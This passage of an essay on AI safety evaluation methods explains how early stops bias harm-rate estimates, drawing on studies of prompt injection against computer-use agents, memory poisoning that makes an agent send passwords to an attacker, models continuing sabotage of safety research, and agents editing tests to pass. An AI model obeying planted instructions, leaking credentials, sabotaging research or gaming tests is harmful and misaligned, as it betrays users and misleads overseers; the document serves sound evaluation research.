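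The method's accuracy depends on how faithfully the saved copy restores the original situation. If the chance of harm in resumed runs is off by up to 5 percentage points, and 40% of episodes need resuming, the overall rate can be off by up to 2 points. Starting from a clean workspace can be much less accurate. In a test where a second agent took over a first agent's work, clean-workspace runs gave a harm rate of 17.8%, against 11.5% in live runs and about 12% in runs from the saved handover. *AGENT-RISK* also assumes that the agent doesn't know about the rule in advance. When the researchers told the agent about a rule, it gave up more often than they had predicted from the log.

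If an outside rule ends the episode instead, evaluators can determine the result from the log, as long as it records the step at which each harmful act happened. If the rule would have stopped the agent at step 5, harm at step 3 counts but harm at step 8 does not. With these step records, Zhao and colleagues could show with 95% confidence that the harm rate under one such rule was at most 6.4%. Without them, the upper limit from the same 300 episodes was 15.9%.

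## Can a test be built so that more episodes reach the choice?

Evaluators can use bounds and adjustments to account for early stops after they happen. They can also prevent some early stops when designing a test, for example by starting each episode at the choice point or by switching off whatever ends it early. Each of these changes alters what the test measures, so evaluators have to check that the new rate can still be used to answer the original question.

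### Starting at the choice point

In the email test, the evaluator could hand the agent a finished draft and a working send tool instead of waiting for it to get that far. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, did something similar for prompt injection. Their agents operate a computer with access to copies of a web forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, where an attacker has planted instructions. In early trials, GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the planted text, so the researchers scripted the first steps, and most of their tests begin with that page open. For 50 tasks they also let the agents start from the beginning, and recorded by hand how each run ended:

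| Agent | Attack success, starting at the text | Attack success, full task | Full tasks where the agent never found the text | Full tasks where it tried to obey but failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% | 15 | 7 |
| Operator, checks off | 94% | 42% | 11 | 2 |
| Operator, checks on | 46% | 10% | 4 | 2 |

(Operator is OpenAI's computer-use agent. Its checks ask the user to approve critical actions and warn about suspected injections.)

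Liao and colleagues attribute the gap between the two rates largely to limited ability, such as not finding the page. That explanation fits the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If every run in the last two columns had ended in a successful attack, its full-task rate would be 94%, close to the 100% it scored when it started at the text. The same calculation for Operator without checks gives only 68%, well short of 94%, because in 16 runs it ignored the planted text and carried on with the user's task.

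Two features of the design probably explain much of the rest. First, the tests that start at the text count an attack as successful if it works in any of three runs, while the breakdown of full tasks lists one outcome per task. Over the whole benchmark, attacks on Operator without checks worked at least once in three runs on 30.9% of tasks, but the success rate per run, calculated from the published counts, was only 17.8%. Second, the researchers picked these 50 tasks because attacks on them succeeded most often in the tests that start at the text, so luck probably inflates the first column more than the second.

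Stronger agents need this remedy less. Claude Opus 4.6 found the text in all 50 full tasks.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, used the same idea to skip the first half of a two-part attack. They studied OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps files about its owner and its own rules and reads them at the start of every session. In phase 1, the attacker gets the agent to write something false into these files, such as a web address described as the owner's backup site. In phase 2, somebody asks the agent to back up its passwords, and it sends them to the attacker. An agent that won't write the false entry never reaches phase 2 with it in place, so the researchers also ran phase 2 with the entry already in the files. These are the results for 26 attacks on the files that define the agent's identity and its owner's profile, with five runs each:

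| Model | Wrote the false entry | Harm, full attack | Harm, entry pre-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.4% | 75.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 63.1% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 33.1% | 60.8% |

The harm rate for Opus 4.6 is 33.1% when an attacker has to go through the agent and 60.8% when the attacker can write to the files directly.

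Pre-loading the entry seems to do more than get past the agent's refusal to write it. If that were its only effect, the harm rate could rise by at most the share of entries the agent had declined to write. Opus 4.6 declined 34.6% and its rate rose by 27.7 points, which is within that limit. But GPT-5.4 declined only 3.8% and its rate rose by 13.1 points. Chance may explain some of the excess, because GPT-5.4's results varied by several points from run to run. The researchers' version of the entry may also have been more persuasive than the one the agent would have written.

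The agent also has to be able to see the choice. Some attacks in the same study hid a harmful command in a script that came with a new skill. Opus 4.6 caused the harm every time, compared with 3.3% of the time when the instruction was in the skill's written description. Most models run such scripts without reading them, according to Wang, Tu and colleagues. The agent never decided to do harm in these runs, so they measure its carelessness more than its willingness.

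### Continuing a history that the agent didn't write

Some choices come up so rarely that an evaluator can't wait for the agent to reach them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, two Claude models often refused to do the safety research that they might have sabotaged. In UK AISI's follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, four newer Claude models worked as research agents in 297 scenarios. The two most recent, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, refused close to none, so nearly all of their scenarios reached the choice of whether to sabotage. None of the four models sabotaged research unprompted. If a model faced each scenario once, refused none of them, and the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper limit on its sabotage rate would be about 1%.

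The institute then added a test in which a separate model wrote histories of an agent that had already begun to sabotage the research. The researchers cut these histories at various points and gave them to the tested model as its own earlier work. The tested model could correct the problem and report it, or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

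The model now chooses whether to continue sabotage, not whether to start it. We can't tell from these results whether continuing sabotage and starting it predict each other, because none of the four models started it. UK AISI describes the relationship as unclear. The continuation rate does apply directly to one real situation, in which a model takes over work that another model began.

A model may also notice that it didn't write the history. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had models continue a misaligned history, then asked them whether the earlier messages were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 said "not me" 88% of the time. That figure may overstate how often it recognized that the messages weren't its own, because the researchers had no misaligned histories that Opus 4.5 had written itself and so couldn't measure how often it would wrongly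 disown its own work. The related model Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful programming runs, which shows that a model can say "not me" almost by default.

A better-controlled experiment used harmless preferences, such as whether the model favoured small-studio games or blockbusters. The researchers inserted text into Opus 4.5's side of the conversation that argued against its usual preference. When asked, it identified 9–35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never disowned text it had written. In another 12–28% of cases, it returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. So a model can resist a prepared history without recognising that someone else wrote it. In a separate test, models asked only to continue an altered conversation almost never mentioned the change.

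These findings don't show whether the continuation rates are too high or too low. A model that recognises that a history was prepared might behave better than it would after a history it had produced itself, which would make 7% too low. But a half-finished plan might also lead a model to continue something it would never have started, which would make the rate too high.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of borrowed and self-written histories, using ordinary chat. GPT-5.4 wrote the next answer in real ChatGPT conversations from the period when GPT-5.2 was in use, and in conversations that GPT-5.4 had held itself. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the rates under the two sets of histories differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

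Other differences between the simulation and real use caused larger errors. For one behaviour, called calculator hacking, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simulation's tools and settings. Their results suggest that borrowed histories cause limited error when they are everyday conversations with a closely related model. But a history of deliberate sabotage is much further from anything the tested model would write, and the study covers only the next answer, not a long task.

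If the agent sometimes reaches the situation by itself, the evaluator can avoid the problem by resuming one of the agent's own saved episodes, as *AGENT-RISK* did. This doesn't help with sabotage that no model has been seen to start.

### Removing whatever stops the episode

An evaluator can also switch off a filter or a safety check and run the same tasks again. Operator's checks are a good example. In the 50 full tasks, they stopped 33 runs, and attacks succeeded in 5 of the others. With the checks off, attacks succeeded in 21. If the checks do nothing except stop runs, the calculation used for the email filter gives:

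harm among stopped runs = (21 − 5) / 33 = 48%

Among the runs that the checks didn't stop, the rate was 29% (5 of 17). Assuming that the stopped runs were like the others would therefore have understated the danger. However, with so few tasks, the 95% interval around the 48% is about 24% to 73%.

With the checks on, Liao and colleagues assume that the user rejects the harmful action whenever a check comes up while the agent is carrying it out; with the checks off, the user approves everything. Neither setting describes a real user. If real users approved half of the approval requests without looking, the harm rate would be about halfway between the rates in the two settings, at 26%.

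Refusals are harder to remove without changing the model. A developer can test a version trained not to refuse, but the result then describes that version. Whether this is a problem depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure ability or willingness.

Removing refusals makes sense when a test measures ability. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) examines models from which the researchers had removed some internal connections. Some of these models refused almost every request that involved harmful content, even when asked only to recognise harm or explain it. Anyone who looked only at those refusals might conclude that the models had lost these abilities. The researchers therefore suppressed refusals for part of the testing, and they also report each model's refusal rate before suppression. Readers can then see how each model behaves without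 the suppression and what abilities its refusals might be hiding.

The altered version is weaker evidence of willingness, because the training may also have changed the later choice. The evaluator can partly check this on tasks that the original model didn't refuse. If the altered version still sends the fraudulent email in about 40% of runs on the email tasks that reached the choice, the training may not have changed that choice. If it sends the email in 70%, its behaviour on the tasks the original refused can't be used to estimate the original's. Even a matching 40% doesn't prove that the two versions would behave alike on those tasks.

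If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the altered version's behavior is worth measuring in itself, because other people will be able to retrain the model in the same way.

### Randomising at the choice point

An evaluator who wants to measure manipulability can let some episodes end early and apply the pressure only once an episode has reached the choice. *Knowing When to Intervene* describes such an experiment with Qwen3.5 Flash, a small model from Alibaba. The researchers gave it 103 programming problems, each in an ordinary version and a version whose tests contradict each other. The agent could submit up to six solutions, or stop and report that the tests were inconsistent. The researchers instructed it not to edit the tests.

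After each of the first five failed submissions, the software chose at random, with equal chances, between a neutral note and an adversarial one that encouraged the agent to break the rules. The episode counted as a violation if the agent edited a test or passed the contradictory ones, which no honest solution can do. The table gives the increase in violations by the end of the episode when the agent got the adversarial note instead of the neutral one:

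| Situation just before the note | Increase in violations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First submission has failed | 3.3 points | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| Fifth submission has failed | 9.4 points | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than half of the tests pass | 0.3 points | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% of the tests pass, but not all | 5.7 points | 2.3 to 9.2 |

These comparisons are fair because the random draw comes after the agent has reached the point in question. The note can't have affected which episodes got there, so the episodes with each kind of note are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. The groups in the table also depend only on facts known before the draw. Grouping by something that happened later, such as whether the agent submitted again, would have brought back the selection bias.

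The evaluator also doesn't have to work out which tasks are in the always-reaching group, because the log records which episodes were still running at each draw.

The estimates, including the 9.4 points, apply only to episodes that were still running at the fifth failure. The others had already ended because the agent solved the problem, reported inconsistent tests, or broke the rules. The agent might have reacted differently to a note in those episodes.

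For the same reason, the rise from 3.3 to 9.4 points doesn't establish that an agent becomes easier to manipulate as a task goes on, although the researchers read the pattern that way. The two figures come from different sets of episodes, and their intervals overlap. Also, an agent that got the neutral note after the first failure may still get adversarial notes later, which could shrink the measured effect of the first note. The fifth note's measured effect can't shrink this way because no more notes follow it.

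The researchers left out 18 of the 1,236 episodes (1.5%) because the final outcome was missing. Even this small loss could affect the results, because randomisation doesn't protect against losses that happen after random assignment, and some of the effects in the table are only a few percentage points.

In the email test, the evaluator could show the false claim of the customer's consent to a random half of the agents that finish a draft. This wouldn't measure the effect of putting an attack in the opening prompt, where it may work mainly by preventing refusals. The method also needs many episodes that reach the choice. With only 30, 15 in each group, the 95% interval around the difference between the groups would extend about 35 percentage points either way.

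### Twins, logged reasons and a pilot

Three other measures take little effort and fit almost any test. The first is a harmless twin of each task, as in *AgentHarm* and *SEAM*. For the email test, the twin could ask the agent to look up the same customer, copy the tone of the same letter and send an ordinary appointment reminder. An agent that fails at both tasks probably lacks the ability, while one that completes only the twin is probably unwilling to commit the fraud.

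Twins can also show that a defence works for the wrong reason. Wang, Tu and colleagues told their agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their own files. With this instruction, the share of false entries that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote fell from 92.6% to 16.8%, but the share of matching legitimate updates it wrote, such as noting a refund policy, also fell, from 100% to 13.2%. The instruction had made the agent reluctant to change its files at all. Without the instruction, Opus 4.6 wrote every legitimate update but only 68.4% of the false entries, so it probably left out the rest because of their content.

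The twin should have the same limits as the harmful task, and those limits have to be loose enough for an agent to finish either one. Liao and colleagues first checked that each agent could finish the users' tasks within ten steps without an attack. Under attack, Operator finished only 76.8% of them, probably in part because following the planted instructions used up steps.

The second measure is to log what ended each run, at which step, and whether the agent had seen the material that the test is about. A description of the ending isn't enough, because a provider block, a crash and a silent refusal can look the same. In the full tasks, the researchers labelled ten of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs "sudden termination", meaning that the agent stopped and did nothing more, which could describe any of the three.

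A complete set of reasons also makes missing runs easy to spot. The breakdown for Claude Opus 4.5 covers 46 of the 50 tasks, and the model's published attack success rate of 83% is 38 of those 46. Over all 50 tasks, the rate could be from 76% to 84%, depending on the results of the four missing tasks.

The third measure is a pilot, a small first round that shows how many episodes reach the choice. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate harm given a choice to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. The hardest case is a true rate of 50%, which requires

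1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385 reached episodes

The number of episodes to start is 385 divided by the reaching share. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the planted text in 35 of 50 full tasks, a share of 70%, so the evaluator would need to start 385 / 0.70 = 550 episodes. A pilot of 50 gives only a rough estimate, however. The 95% interval for the share runs from about 56% to 81%, and at 56% the evaluator would need almost 690 episodes. In the email test, where only 30% of episodes reach the choice, the number is about 1,280. (If the evaluator runs the same few tasks many times, the results will resemble each other and the test will need more episodes still.)

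The pilot should report the share of episodes that reach the choice separately for each kind of task, because a larger sample won't help with a kind whose episodes never reach it. The evaluator has to redesign those tasks or limit the conclusion to the others.
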